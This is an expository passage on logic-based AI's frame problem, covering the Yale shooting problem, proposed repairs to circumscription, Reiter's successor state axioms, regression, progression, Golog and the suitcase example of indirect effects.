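Across the three steps of the story, each model has exactly one exception. In the expected model it is (alive, shoot, S2), and in the rival it is (loaded, wait, S1). Neither model's set of exceptions contains the other's, so neither set is smaller.

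Both models are minimal, because every model must have at least one of the two exceptions. By axiom 2, the gun is loaded in S1. If it is still loaded in S2, axiom 3 makes (alive, shoot, S2) an exception. If it isn't, it was loaded before the wait but not after, so axiom 4 makes (loaded, wait, S1) an exception. Since no model is free of exceptions and each of these two has only one, neither set of exceptions can be made smaller.

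Circumscription implies only what is true in both minimal models. Fred is alive in S1 and S2, the gun is loaded in S1, and Fred is either alive or dead in S3.

Hanks and McDermott traced the two models to the order in which a reasoner makes its assumptions. Someone who starts at S0 assumes that loading and waiting change nothing else, concludes that the gun is loaded in S2, and must accept that the shot is an exception. Someone who starts at the end can first assume that the shot leaves Fred alive. By axiom 3, the gun was then not loaded in S2, so the wait must have been the exception. People reason forward in time without noticing, but circumscription compares sets of exceptions without regard to the order of events.

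The problem also arose outside circumscription. Hanks and McDermott restated the story in Raymond Reiter's default logic, where a rule permits a conclusion as long as it is consistent with everything else the reasoner accepts, and got the same two outcomes. They reported the same for the nonmonotonic logic that McDermott had developed with Jon Doyle, and for a version of the story that did not use the situation calculus.

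### What the story tested

The story made a good test because any child who knows what a gun does can say how it ends. Hanks and McDermott complained that logicians had been studying the technical properties of nonmonotonic logics, while people with practical problems chose default rules by intuition and hoped that some logic would justify them. Hardly anyone had written down axioms for a practical problem and worked out what followed. Inertia was the obvious choice because researchers had long assumed that these logics would handle it.

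The Yale shooting problem tested theories on paper, not machines. McCarthy had applied his proposal to a world of blocks that can be moved and painted, and according to Lifschitz he hoped that only the right blocks would change in every minimal model. He was wrong, and the shooting story is a much simpler counterexample than anything in the blocks world. One such story can refute a general claim about inertia, but getting the story right proves much less, since a theorist who knows the answer can adjust the theory to produce it.

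Baker and Ginsberg (1989), in *Temporal Projection and Explanation*, cite about ten proposed solutions to the Yale shooting problem and remark that later analysis, "most of it over coffee tables", had found technical flaws in most of them. Often another story just as short revealed the flaw.

### Preferring later changes

The repair that follows most directly from the diagnosis is to take the order of time into account when comparing models. Yoav Shoham called this chronological minimisation. It prefers models in which exceptions come as late as possible. In *The Logic of Persistence*, Kautz (1986) gave a version that generalises circumscription. One model is better than another if both contain the same changes up to some moment and the first model's changes at that moment are a proper subset of the second's, regardless of what happens later.

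In the shooting story, the two models agree until the wait. The rival model then contains a change and the expected model does not, so the expected model, in which Fred dies, is preferred. A program by Hanks also worked this way, computing how long each fact lasts by working forward in time.

Shoham started from the preferred models instead of adapting an existing logic. According to *Computing with Causal Theories* (Tin, 1990), his logic of chronological ignorance comes with a restricted class of theories that he called causal theories. Hanks and McDermott report that these theories have only one chronologically minimal model when one minimises what is known about each situation. Vladimir Lifschitz proposed a third version, pointwise circumscription, which minimises exceptions one at a time in an order that the axioms can specify.

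Kautz himself described the case in which chronological minimisation fails. He leaves his car in the parking lot in the morning and, while in his office, can reasonably infer that it is still there. Suppose the car is there at time 1, but he looks out of the window at time 1000 and sees that it is gone. It could have disappeared at any of the 999 moments from 2 to 1000, and each possibility involves a single change. Chronological minimisation selects the latest, which implies that the car vanished just before he looked, although a thief could just as well have taken it five minutes after he parked.

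Plain circumscription handles the stolen car correctly. None of the 999 single changes is contained in any other, so it implies only that the car disappeared at some point in between. This works because circumscription minimizes change without regard to when it happens, the same property that makes it fail on the shooting problem.

Kautz concluded that handling persistence properly requires a richer theory of causation. Preferring later changes works when the order in time matches the order of causes, as when a loaded gun leads to a death. It has no basis when later evidence is used to work out what happened earlier. Hanks and McDermott raised another doubt about the method. If several years passed between the wait and the shot, it would be reasonable to assume that the gun was no longer loaded.

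Baker and Ginsberg strengthened the objection with a "murder mystery". Fred is alive at the start, someone shoots at him, time passes, and afterwards he is dead. Nobody has said whether the gun was loaded, but the natural conclusion is that it was. Chronological minimisation puts the death as late as possible, during the wait. Fred must then have survived the shot, which would mean the gun was empty. Preferring exceptions to come as early as possible instead moves the death to the shot but still doesn't imply that the gun was loaded.

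### Minimising causes

Another group of repairs left time alone and changed what is minimised. In *Formal Theories of Action (Preliminary Report)* (1987), Lifschitz replaced abnormality with a predicate for causal laws, and Brian Haugh made a related proposal. McCarthy (1987), in *Mathematical Logic in Artificial Intelligence*, reproduces Lifschitz's axioms. The ones about the gun are:

`causes(load, loaded, true)`
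`causes(shoot, loaded, false)`
`causes(shoot, alive, false)`
`precond(loaded, shoot)`

An action succeeds in a situation if all its preconditions hold there. Under two general axioms, a successful action gives each fluent it affects the value specified by `causes`, and every other fluent keeps its value. Circumscribing `causes` and `precond` then rules out causal laws and preconditions beyond those the axioms require.

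The expected model needs only the three causal laws in the list. The rival model, in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait, needs those three and a fourth, `causes(wait, loaded, false)`, so it is not minimal. Comparing the sets of laws now gives the right answer without any reference to time, because a causal law mentions no situation. Under the old axioms, an exception at one moment could be swapped for an exception at another, but the law that shooting kills is needed even in a model where the victim survives.

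The approach also gives the right answer in the murder mystery, because a loaded gun explains the death without a new law. It handles the stolen car less well. If waiting is the only recorded action, only a law that waiting makes parked cars disappear can explain the loss, and under that law the car is gone after the first moment. To avoid this, the designer has to include theft among the possible events.

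Hanks and McDermott objected that these causal axioms were unnatural, whereas nonmonotonic logics were supposed to let people write down inertia as they naturally think of it. Baker and Ginsberg found a more technical weakness. Suppose one adds a fluent `dead`, which is true exactly when `alive` is false. Shooting should then also cause `dead` to become true, and ideally circumscription would supply that law. But circumscription also allows a model in which loading the gun kills Fred. He is then dead before the shot, so shooting need not cause `dead` to become true. This model has laws about loading in place of the law about shooting. Neither model's set of laws contains the other's, so there is again a rival model.

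### Exceptions without a history

Andrew Baker returned to minimising abnormality and looked for the fault in how situations are defined. In the situation calculus, S2 is the result of loading and then waiting. An exception in S2 depends on that history, so changing what happened during the wait can remove it. Baker wanted to keep fixed which fluents hold in each situation and vary which situation an action leads to. He also added an axiom that a situation exists for every consistent combination of fluents, even if the story never reaches it.

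Baker and Ginsberg use a closely related idea that is easier to follow. They attach exceptions to states, which are combinations of fluent values. The shooting story has four states, because Fred is either alive or dead and the gun is either loaded or unloaded. Every state has a situation, so there is one in which Fred is alive and the gun is loaded, and shooting there must kill him. Every model therefore contains the exception "shooting changes `alive` when Fred is alive and the gun is loaded", even a model in which the story goes differently.

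Even though Fred survives in the rival, its set still contains the exception for shooting. It also needs another exception, "waiting changes `loaded` when Fred is alive and the gun is loaded", so its set is strictly larger and no longer minimal. In the murder mystery, the exception for shooting is likewise already in the set. Attributing the death to the shot adds no exception, while a death during the wait would need a new one, so the gun must have been loaded.

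This repair explains the mistake best, because it shows how the rival got rid of an exception it should have had to keep. But Baker and Ginsberg admit that requiring a complete description of every state is fairly restrictive. Baker's 1991 article, *Nonmonotonic reasoning in the framework of situation calculus*, keeps the axiom about existing situations, which is simple to state for Fred and the gun. In general, though, stating it takes a further circumscription and leads to a third-order formula, which requires an even more powerful logic than circumscription already does.

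### McDermott gives up on logic

Hanks and McDermott knew of Shoham's and Lifschitz's early repairs when they published, but were not reassured. Circumscription had been appealing because one simple addition to classical logic would pick out the right conclusions in any subject. Now somebody had to work out which models people prefer for each kind of problem, then find a formula that selected them. Hanks and McDermott considered the preference the real theory of reasoning and the circumscription axioms "hopefully harmless decorations". In a 1985 report, which Kautz quotes, they went further and said that if the logics failed and a program gave the best available account of the reasoning, logic would begin to look less attractive as a language for AI.

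McCarthy replied in January 1986, in *Notes on "Temporal Reasoning and Default Logics"*. He thought the problem important but was surprised that Hanks and McDermott drew such general conclusions from so little evidence. He suggested that revised axioms might well solve it, for example by treating causes as objects, which is close to what Lifschitz did a year later. He argued that to show logic could not handle this kind of reasoning, someone would have to find a general property of the reasoning that logical systems lack. He added that this had happened once before, when researchers realised that everyday reasoning is nonmonotonic and that everything then called logic was monotonic.

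This is a fair standard, and a single example like the Yale shooting problem doesn't meet it. But the example does show that some specific proposals fail, including McCarthy's own.

McDermott made the wider case against the logicist position in "A Critique of Pure Reason", which *Computational Intelligence* published with replies in 1987. Logicists held that researchers should write down what people know in logic before writing programs that use it. Reichgelt (1987) lists Patrick Hayes, McCarthy and several others who had adopted this position, "and indeed Drew McDermott himself". In *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology* (1987), Doyle describes McDermott as attacking the views that most reasoning is deductive and that logic is the proper theory of thinking. One of McDermott's counterexamples was the inference from an empty soda cup to its cause, which is not a deduction. According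 to Doyle, McDermott saw no alternative to programming straight away and was sorry to give up the attractions of the logicist method.

Doyle, who had helped to invent one of the failed logics, largely agreed with the criticism. He thought the mistake was to treat reasoning as filling in what follows from one's beliefs. To him, reasoning was something an agent does, and the conclusions worth drawing depend on what the agent wants as well as what it believes. On this view, a default is a preference for making a certain assumption. But he considered McDermott too pessimistic about method. He thought researchers could still specify a system's beliefs, preferences and plans before programming it, as long as they did not expect logic to supply all the concepts.

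Others were less gentle. Israel (1987) opened *On McDermott's First Critique* by recalling the disillusioned Communist who becomes fiercer than any born conservative, though he allowed that McDermott was too reasonable to fit the type. Bobrow and Stefik (1987), by contrast, complained in *Searching Beyond Reason* that McDermott's critique had not gone far enough. They compared him to a child who has worked out that there is no Santa Claus and wants somebody to find a flaw in the argument.

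In his reply, *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986), McCarthy granted that the soda cup example takes more than deduction but held that deduction is still an essential part of it. He conceded that nobody had yet written down what people know independently of how they use it, because nobody had a general enough formalism, and that even toy worlds posed serious unsolved problems. But he noted that formal work on nonmonotonic reasoning was less than ten years old, and that his group alone had produced two new solutions to the problem of Fred's death since McDermott wrote his article. "We logicists will keep at it," he wrote, and the only way to beat them was to find something much better that wasn't logic in disguise.

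He was more cautious a year later, in *Mathematical Logic in Artificial Intelligence*. Lifschitz's axioms worked for this story, but he expected them to need further changes, and he did not know whether anyone could write a large body of common sense in them "without getting other unpleasant surprises". He also accepted that approaches closer to biology might eventually succeed.

### The default that nobody had tried

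Hanks and McDermott claimed that the logics they examined were inherently unable to represent the story, but this was too strong for default logic. Lifschitz points out in his history of the subject that Reiter had suggested a different default in 1980, which applies directly to fluents. If a fluent is true before an action, it is also true afterwards, provided that this is consistent to assume. Hanks and McDermott instead used McCarthy's abnormality predicate and added a default that things are not abnormal. In 1987 nobody had yet used Reiter's version to describe a particular domain.

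Reiter's default is not enough if the effect of shooting is written as an ordinary implication, because an implication can also be used backward. If a reasoner assumes by default that Fred is alive after the shot, it follows that the gun was not loaded, so the reasoner can no longer consistently assume that it stayed loaded during the wait. The rules therefore still allow the rival outcome, in which Fred survives. One can instead write the effect as a one-way rule, which permits the inference from a loaded gun to Fred's death but not the reverse. Nothing then blocks the default assumption that the gun stays loaded, and Fred dies in the only outcome the rules allow.

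One-way rules came from logic programming. In 1987 researchers noticed that rules in the programming language Prolog correspond to defaults, so existing software could already do some of this reasoning. By 2001 a program called the RCS Advisor was using a version of Reiter's default to check whether the Space Shuttle could still manoeuvre in orbit when several parts of its control system had failed. The program applied the default to wires, which keep their value from one moment to the next just as the gun in the story stays loaded.

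## Fragile objects and bombs: Reiter's solution in the situation calculus

Raymond Reiter, whose frame default had gone unused for years, found another solution that works in ordinary monotonic logic. In the nonmonotonic approaches, a reasoner assumed as little change as possible, and the Yale shooting problem arose because change could be minimized in more than one way. Reiter instead had the designer list everything that can change a fluent and state in the logic that nothing else can. He called this "a simple solution (sometimes)" in the subtitle of *The frame problem in the situation calculus* (1991).

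### From effect axioms to a successor state axiom

His example is about broken objects. If a robot r drops an object x, x breaks if it is fragile. If a bomb b explodes, it breaks whatever is next to it. A robot can also repair an object. The effect axioms are:

`fragile(x) → broken(x, do(drop(r, x), s))`
`beside(b, x, s) → broken(x, do(explode(b), s))`
`¬broken(x, do(repair(r, x), s))`

Each formula is about one kind of action. Reiter rewrote them with a variable a that can stand for any action. The first then means that if a is the action of some robot dropping x, and x is fragile, x is broken after a. The two ways of breaking an object now have the same conclusion, so they fit into one formula, in which ∃ means "there is some":

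`∃r (a = drop(r, x) ∧ fragile(x)) ∨ ∃b (a = explode(b) ∧ beside(b, x, s)) → broken(x, do(a, s))`
`∃r (a = repair(r, x)) → ¬broken(x, do(a, s))`

Let `breaks(x, a, s)` abbreviate everything to the left of the arrow in the first formula, and let `mends(x, a, s)` do the same for the second. The two formulas only restate the effect axioms more tidily, and they do not yet imply that a vase stays whole when somebody paints it.

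The next step adds an assumption, that the two conditions cover every way in which an action can break or mend something. If a vase was whole before an action and is broken after it, then either a robot dropped it and it was fragile, or a bomb went off beside it:

`¬broken(x, s) ∧ broken(x, do(a, s)) → breaks(x, a, s)`
`broken(x, s) ∧ ¬broken(x, do(a, s)) → mends(x, a, s)`

Schubert (1990), in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem*, named such formulas explanation closure axioms because they limit the possible explanations for a change to a fixed list. His later article, *Explanation Closure*, illustrates the idea with the colour of a wall. If the colour changes only if someone paints or wallpapers the wall, anyone who knows that nobody did either can conclude that the colour has not changed.

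The closure axioms are frame axioms in disguise. Rearranging the second one gives:

`broken(x, s) ∧ ¬mends(x, a, s) → broken(x, do(a, s))`

A broken object stays broken after any action that does not repair it. The variable a ranges over all actions, so this one formula covers painting, telephoning and opening a door.

Reiter did not invent all the parts. Edwin Pednault had found a systematic way to produce frame axioms from effect axioms, but it gave separate ones for each pair of an action and a fluent. Andrew Haas, whom Schubert credited with the idea of explanation closure, had short formulas that covered all actions at once, as did Schubert and Ernest Davis, but a person had to think of each formula. Reiter's procedure produces the short formulas mechanically from the effect axioms. It ends by combining the two effect formulas and the two closure axioms into one successor state axiom,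 a formula that gives exactly when a fluent holds after any action:

`broken(x, do(a, s)) ↔ breaks(x, a, s) ∨ (broken(x, s) ∧ ¬mends(x, a, s))`

An object is broken after an action if and only if a robot has just dropped it and it is fragile, a bomb has just exploded next to it, or it was already broken and the action did not repair it.

To see why this follows, suppose the object is broken after action a. Then a did not mend it, since mending would have left it whole. If it was broken before, the last case applies. If it was whole before, the first closure axiom implies that a broke it. Conversely, the effect axioms imply that an object is broken after a if a breaks it, and the rearranged closure axiom implies that a broken object stays broken if a does not mend it.

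The successor state axiom is equivalent to the four formulas only if no action can both break and mend the same object. The theory also needs unique names axioms, which state that actions with different names are different actions. Without them, the theory would allow painting a vase to be the same action as dropping it.

The formula has the same form as McCarthy's axiom for the STRIPS database. But Reiter's axiom is about the world rather than a database, and its conditions can depend on circumstances, such as where the bomb is. The facts about the starting situation can also be incomplete.

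### Fred again

The Yale shooting story now has one ending. As before, no action in it unloads the gun, so its two fluents have these axioms:

`loaded(do(a, s)) ↔ a = load ∨ loaded(s)`
`alive(do(a, s)) ↔ alive(s) ∧ ¬(a = shoot ∧ loaded(s))`

Loading makes the gun loaded, waiting leaves it loaded, and the shot kills Fred. The rival model, in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait, violates the first axiom. Nothing is minimised, so there is no choice about where to put the exception.

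The axioms also give the right answer in the murder mystery. By the second axiom, only a shot from a loaded gun can kill Fred, so the gun was loaded. The stolen car problem shows the limit of the method. If theft is the only action that removes a parked car, and the recorded actions are all waits, the axioms imply that the car is still there, so seeing an empty space contradicts them. The designer must allow for an unrecorded theft, as Lifschitz's causal laws also required.

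Lifschitz had also assumed that the list of causes was complete, but he did so inside the logic, by circumscribing the predicate for causal laws. Reiter made the assumption once, when writing the axioms. The step that a reasoner might later have to retract is therefore outside the logic, and everything after it is ordinary deduction.

### Counting the axioms again

For 100 actions and 100 fluents, McCarthy and Hayes's count gives up to 10,000 action-fluent pairs. Soutchanski (2025), in *Introduction to Situation Calculus*, puts the worst case at 20,000 frame axioms, because each pair needs one formula for when the fluent stays true and another for when it stays false. Reiter's method needs 200 axioms: one successor state axiom for each fluent and one precondition axiom for each action.

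A precondition axiom gives the conditions under which an action is possible. In a version of the example from Brachman and Levesque, a robot can repair something if and only if it has glue and the thing is broken:

`poss(repair(r, x), s) ↔ hasGlue(r, s) ∧ broken(x, s)`

Soutchanski acknowledges that this approach to the qualification problem ignores all "minor" qualifications. For the 1969 telephone call, the designer would decide which of the seven obstacles to include and act as if the others did not exist.

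The total of 200 leaves out the unique names axioms. For 100 actions, there are 4,950 axioms for the pairs of different names, plus one for each action stating that two instances of it are the same only if their arguments are the same. These all follow one pattern, so a program can generate them.

Having fewer axioms would not help if each one were very long. According to Brachman and Levesque, the length of a successor state axiom is roughly proportional to the number of actions that affect its fluent. If each of the 100 actions changes five fluents, there are 500 effects to describe, an average of five per axiom. The axioms stay short on average because each action changes only a few fluents. *Explaining Explanation Closure* (1996) describes the same reduction for closure axioms in general, where one axiom per fluent, or two in Reiter's version, replaces the separate frame axioms for each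 pair of action and fluent.

### Why only sometimes

The most demanding condition is that the list of causes must be complete. Suppose the designer forgets that hitting a vase with a hammer breaks it. In a theory with hand-written frame axioms, such an omission often leaves open whether the vase survives. A successor state axiom assumes that the list is complete, so the theory wrongly implies that the vase survives.

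The designer also can't just add the missing effect later, because together with the old successor state axiom it would imply that a whole vase is both broken and not broken after the blow. Instead, the designer has to add the hammer to the effect axioms and derive the successor state axiom again. The vat of yellow paint caused the same kind of trouble for frame axioms, but here the repair changes only one formula, which can be derived mechanically.

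Actions must also have definite outcomes, because a successor state axiom determines whether a fluent holds after an action from what was true before it. Nothing true before a coin toss determines whether the coin will show heads, so there is no condition to put on the right-hand side of the axiom. Soutchanski gives a second example, picking up an unspecified block, after which the robot holds a block but the description does not determine which one.

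Constraints that produce indirect effects are also difficult to handle. For a vase to break when a robot drops the tray it is on, the designer must have included "dropping the tray that x is on" among the ways of breaking x. The basic version also leaves out durations, simultaneous actions and continuous change. Reiter's "sometimes" therefore refers to cases where simple, deterministic actions happen one at a time and every effect is written out.

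### Regression: from a later situation back to the first

A theory of this kind can answer questions about the result of a sequence of actions by regression, which rewrites a question about a later situation as an equivalent question about S0. McCarthy and Hayes defined a situation as a state of the universe, but regression relies on a different definition. In a 1997 contribution to the Electronic News Journal on Reasoning about Actions and Change, Reiter insisted that a situation is a history, a finite sequence of actions. If a robot drops a vase in S0 and then repairs it, the world may be just as it was, but the situation is no longer S0. The name of the new situation lists both actions, and regression works back through them one at a time.

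Suppose robot R drops a vase and then bomb B explodes. Will the vase be broken? With S1 for the situation after the drop, `do(drop(R, Vase), S0)`, the query is:

`broken(Vase, do(explode(B), S1))`

The first step replaces the query by the right-hand side of the successor state axiom, with `explode(B)` for a and S1 for s. An explosion is neither a drop nor a repair, so those parts disappear and two possibilities remain:

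`beside(B, Vase, S1) ∨ broken(Vase, S1)`

Both are about the situation after the drop, so the second step goes back through the drop. To keep the example short, assume that no action changes what is next to what. The first part then becomes the same fact about S0. The second becomes "the vase is fragile or was already broken", since dropping something is not repairing it:

`beside(B, Vase, S0) ∨ fragile(Vase) ∨ broken(Vase, S0)`

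No actions are left to consider. The vase will be broken if it is fragile, or if it was already broken or next to the bomb at the start. Otherwise it will be whole.

Even if the robot knows only that the vase is fragile or next to the bomb, without knowing which, it can conclude that the vase will end up broken.

Fiora Pirri and Reiter proved a general version of the regression theorem in 1999. It applies to queries whose situations all come from definite sequences of actions starting at S0. Such a query follows from the whole theory if and only if the rewritten query follows from the facts about S0 and the unique names axioms. After regression, a theorem prover can therefore ignore the successor state axioms, the precondition axioms and the general axioms about situations, one of which needs second-order logic. Pirri and Reiter also proved that the whole theory is consistent whenever the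 facts about S0 and the unique names axioms are, so a designer who follows the format cannot introduce a contradiction through the descriptions of actions.

Regression can also check whether a sequence of actions is possible. In Soutchanski's example of a university's records, a student can drop a course only if enrolled in it. Bill registers for a course, drops it, and tries to drop it again. The second drop is possible only if Bill is still enrolled after the first. Regression reduces this condition to "false", so the sequence is impossible whatever the records contained at the start.

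Finding an answer with the theorem can still take a long time, because each step can replace one fluent by several, and the formula may grow exponentially with the number of actions. The question about S0 may also be hard, since no program can decide in every case whether one first-order formula follows from others. The theorem does not cover whether some unspecified plan would reach a goal, because there is no list of actions to work back through.

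Planning programs use a simpler, related method. They start with a set of goal facts, choose an action that adds at least one of them and deletes none, and work out what must be true before that action. STRIPS did this when it worked back from the goal of having Box 2 at b to the requirement that the robot be where Box 2 was. *Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression (Extended Version)* (2025) lists current uses, including controlling robots and monitoring plans as a machine carries them out.

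Researchers have also extended regression beyond Reiter's limits. *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (2024) adapts it to a situation calculus in which an action can have more than one possible outcome, and uses it to reason about which action caused an effect. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026) studies such causes in a situation calculus with time and continuous change.

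### Progression: carrying the facts forward

A robot that has worked all day would have to regress each new question through thousands of actions. The alternative is progression, which updates the description of the world after each action and answers questions from the result. Claßen and Liu (2026), in *On the Size Complexity and Decidability of First-Order Progression*, consider regression less practical because a program must repeat it for every query, whereas one progression serves all later queries.

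STRIPS performs progression when it applies its add and delete lists, which is easy because its database contains only atomic facts. Updating partial knowledge takes more work. Soutchanski (2025), in *Forgetting and Progression*, describes it as forgetting what may be out of date and then adding the new effects. To forget an atomic fact, one writes the formula once with that fact replaced by "true" and once with it replaced by "false", and joins the two versions with "or".

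Suppose a robot knows that the vase or the lamp is broken, and it repairs the vase. Replacing "the vase is broken" by "true" in the disjunction gives a formula that is true whatever the state of the lamp, so the robot no longer has any information about the lamp. It then adds that the vase is whole. A program that kept the old disjunction and added the new fact would conclude that the lamp is broken, which may be false. This is the instability that Lifschitz found in STRIPS. Forgetting removes no more than it has to, so forgetting whether John is a student turns "everyone is a student" into "everyone other than John is a student".

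In 1997 Fangzhen Lin and Reiter gave a general definition of progression and proved that first-order logic sometimes cannot express everything that a set of first-order facts implies about the situation after an action. The new description must not mention the old situation, but it still has to express that some earlier pattern of broken and whole objects fitted the old facts and that the action turned that pattern into the present one. Stating that such a pattern existed requires quantifying over properties of objects rather than over objects, which takes second-order logic, where automated reasoning is much harder.

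Lin and Reiter also considered a simpler definition that always stays within first-order logic, but conjectured that it loses information. Vassos and Levesque examined this conjecture in *How to progress a database III* (2013), and Soutchanski cites their example as showing that the simpler definition is too weak.

Much of the later research therefore looks for kinds of action that avoid the problem. One kind is the local-effect action, which changes only objects named in the action. A first-order progression always exists for a local-effect action. Dropping a vase is a local-effect action, but exploding a bomb is not, because the expression `explode(B)` names only the bomb and the explosion may break any number of things nearby.

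Claßen and Liu worked out how large these progressions become. Let n be the size of the starting facts and m that of the successor state axioms. If a local-effect action can change c atomic facts, the size of the updated description is at most on the order of 2^c (n + m). A fixed vocabulary puts a fixed limit on c, so growth is linear in the size of the theory. Normal actions, a wider class, can affect objects they do not name if the conditions for those effects meet certain restrictions, and their bound is quadratic. The bomb qualifies if the starting facts about what is broken have a suitably simple form. A still wider class, acyclic actions, also has a polynomial bound under reasonable assumptions.

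These bounds are for a single action, and a small description is of limited use if no program can answer questions from it. Claßen and Liu therefore also proved that certain restricted languages are closed under progression, meaning that if the facts before an action are written in the language, the facts afterwards can be too. One such language consists of formulas with at most two variables, for which a program can always determine what follows.

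### Knowing and finding out

An agent often has to act to find something out, as the caller in the 1969 example did by looking up a number. Richard Scherl and Hector Levesque extended Reiter's method to such knowledge-producing actions. They built on Robert Moore's idea that an agent knows something if it is true in every situation the agent considers possible. The relation `K(s′, s)` means that in situation s the agent considers s′ possible. Scherl and Levesque treated K as another fluent with its own successor state axiom.

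Suppose that the only such action is *look*, which reveals whether the vase is broken. Leaving out preconditions, the axiom for K is:

`K(s″, do(a, s)) ↔ ∃s′ (s″ = do(a, s′) ∧ K(s′, s) ∧ (a = look → (broken(Vase, s′) ↔ broken(Vase, s))))`

After any action, the agent replaces each situation it considered possible with the result of doing that action in it. If the action was *look*, the agent keeps only the results in which the vase is as it is in the real situation.

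Suppose a robot in the dark knows that the lamp is whole but not whether the vase is. It considers two kinds of situation possible, one with a broken vase and one with a whole vase, and the lamp is whole in both. The vase is in fact whole, so when the robot looks, it rules out the situations with a broken vase and knows that the vase is whole. It still knows that the lamp is whole, because the lamp is whole in every remaining situation. If the robot knows that the vase is fragile and drops it, it knows without looking that the vase is now broken, because the successor state axiom for `broken` gives that result in every situation the robot considers possible.

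This solves the frame problem for knowledge as well as for the world. Looking changes what the robot knows but does not affect the vase, and the robot does not forget old facts when it learns a new one. Scherl and Levesque proved both properties and extended regression to questions about knowledge. The telephone proof needed a special clause to establish that two facts still held after the lookup. In Reiter's format, looking up a number does not appear in the successor state axioms for where people are and what they have, so the proof works without that clause.

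Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap (2026), in *Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus*, apply the same technique to obligations. In their example, an employee who unlocks a door acquires an obligation to get it locked again. They replace the situations that the agent considers possible with those in which the agent's obligations are met, and something is obligatory if it is true in all of them. An action that produces knowledge reveals whether a fact is true, whereas unlocking the door makes one particular outcome obligatory. An obligation persists until something explicitly ends it. Kalala and colleagues have legal contracts in mind, where paying a fine should settle that fine and leave the person's other contracts unchanged. They also extend regression, so that a question about what someone must do after a series of actions becomes a question about the initial situation.

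### Golog: programs made of actions

Planning from a goal alone can take an enormous amount of search. A conventional program needs no search, but the programmer must settle every detail in advance. Golog ("Algol in logic") is a compromise between the two. Levesque, Reiter and colleagues presented it in *Golog* (1997) as a language for controlling robots, industrial processes and software agents, with a prototype written in Prolog.

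McCarthy and Hayes had looked to ALGOL's assignment statement for a way to describe actions. Golog keeps ALGOL's sequences, conditions and loops, but its basic steps are actions in the world, such as picking up a block. Successor state axioms define what these steps do. A program can leave choices open, which the interpreter settles by reasoning about their consequences.

Brachman and Levesque give a program for clearing a table:

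```
proc ClearTable
  while some block is on the table
    choose a block b that is on the table
    RemoveBlock(b)

proc RemoveBlock(x)
  pickup(x)
  putOnFloor(x)
```

The robot can pick something up only if its hand is empty. The fluent for being on the table has the axiom:

`onTable(x, do(a, s)) ↔ a = putOnTable(x) ∨ (onTable(x, s) ∧ a ≠ pickup(x))`

Blocks A and B are on the table at the start. The interpreter chooses A and adds `pickup(A)` and `putOnFloor(A)` to the sequence. To decide whether to repeat the loop, it must work out what will be on the table after these actions, although no robot has moved yet. By the axiom, A will be gone because it has been picked up, and B will still be there because neither action picks it up. The interpreter therefore adds `pickup(B)` and `putOnFloor(B)`, works out that the table will then be empty, and stops. The four actions then go to the robot.

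The programmer did not specify which block to take first, and never had to state that moving A leaves B in place. According to Lespérance (2024), in *Golog & ConGolog*, the programmer supplies the program, the preconditions and effects of the basic actions, and what is known about the initial situation. The interpreter uses these to look ahead and to keep its model of the world up to date.

In 1997, Golog ran on RHINO, a wheeled robot from the University of Bonn that guided visitors through the Deutsches Museum Bonn for six days. Golog made the high-level decisions about the tour, such as the order of the exhibits. Other software used probabilities to estimate the robot's position and steer it around people. The trial showed that reasoning with successor state axioms can direct a working machine, but a museum tour involves few kinds of action, and the logic did not handle the uncertain part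 of the job.

Later versions of the language deal with more of that uncertainty. In *IndiGolog*, De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues describe a version for agents that sense their surroundings and plan while they operate, so the program need not fix every action in advance. *LTLf Synthesis on First-Order Agent Programs in Nondeterministic Environments* (2024) separates the agent's actions from those of its environment. A robot that serves coffee can decide where to drive but not when a customer orders. The interpreter must then find a policy, a rule for responding to events, that meets the goal however the environment behaves.

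### In what sense the problem is solved

Murray Shanahan, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the frame problem, considers the technical problem "more-or-less solved". He cites his own 1997 book, Reiter's *Knowledge in Action* (2001) and Lifschitz's history of the frame default. Reiter used classical logic with successor state axioms, while Lifschitz defends Reiter's older default, which logic programming eventually made practical. Having more than one workable method strengthens Shanahan's claim, which then does not depend on any single method's assumptions.

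The claim is about representation. A designer who knows what each action does can now describe those effects briefly, and what the action leaves unchanged follows logically. Shanahan also requires a full solution to handle simultaneous actions, uncertain outcomes, continuous change and indirect effects. Reiter's 1991 formula handles none of these in its basic form, but the extensions that followed make the claim reasonable. Shanahan limits the claim to what logic-based AI needs for its research. He notes that the logical problem does not come up in the daily work of researchers who build systems without explicit symbolic descriptions.

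This is real progress by McCarthy and Hayes's standard. Their question "What will happen if I do a certain action?" can now be answered by a precise method, and the Missouri program could check the proof without thousands of frame axioms. But a person must still supply the knowledge that bombs break things and glue mends them. Schubert recognized this difficulty in 1990, suggesting that explanation closure may ultimately be limited by the lack of a uniform way to decide which agents can affect which fluents. He thought probabilistic methods looked promising for making such decisions.

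## A suitcase with two latches: indirect effects and causal laws

Reiter's method requires the designer to list every indirect effect in advance, such as a vase breaking when a robot drops the tray it is on. It would be less work to list only the direct effects of each action, add some general laws about the world, and derive the indirect effects by logic. Lin (2003) illustrates this with the programming language C, where several pointers can refer to the same place in memory. In a large program it is hard to list every pointer whose value changes when a command changes one of them, but the single law that pointers to the same place have the same value covers all the cases.

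Fangzhen Lin had already found a difficulty with this approach to the ramification problem. In *Embracing Causality in Specifying the Indirect Effects of Actions*, Lin (1995) used the example of a suitcase to argue that laws about which fluents are true together are too weak to determine what an action does.

### Two ways to satisfy a constraint

The suitcase has two latches and a spring that opens it when both latches are up. At the start, the left latch is down, the right latch is up and the suitcase is closed. If somebody flips the left latch, anyone would expect both latches to be up and the suitcase to be open.

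The direct effect of the flip is that the left latch is up. The law about the spring is a constraint, a formula that is true in every possible state of the suitcase:

`leftUp ∧ rightUp → open`

With the left latch up, there are four combinations for the other two fluents to consider:

| Left latch | Right latch | Suitcase | What has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| up | up | closed | left latch |
| up | up | open | left latch, suitcase |
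| up | down | closed | left latch, right latch |
| up | down | open | left latch, right latch, suitcase |

The constraint rules out the top row. Minimising change, as circumscription did in the Yale shooting problem, then rules out the bottom row, because it contains every change in the second row and one more. The two middle rows remain. Each has two changes, and neither set contains the other. The logic therefore allows the suitcase to open, but it also allows the right latch to drop when somebody lifts the left one.

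The absurd outcome gets in because the constraint is logically equivalent to another formula:

`leftUp ∧ ¬open → ¬rightUp`

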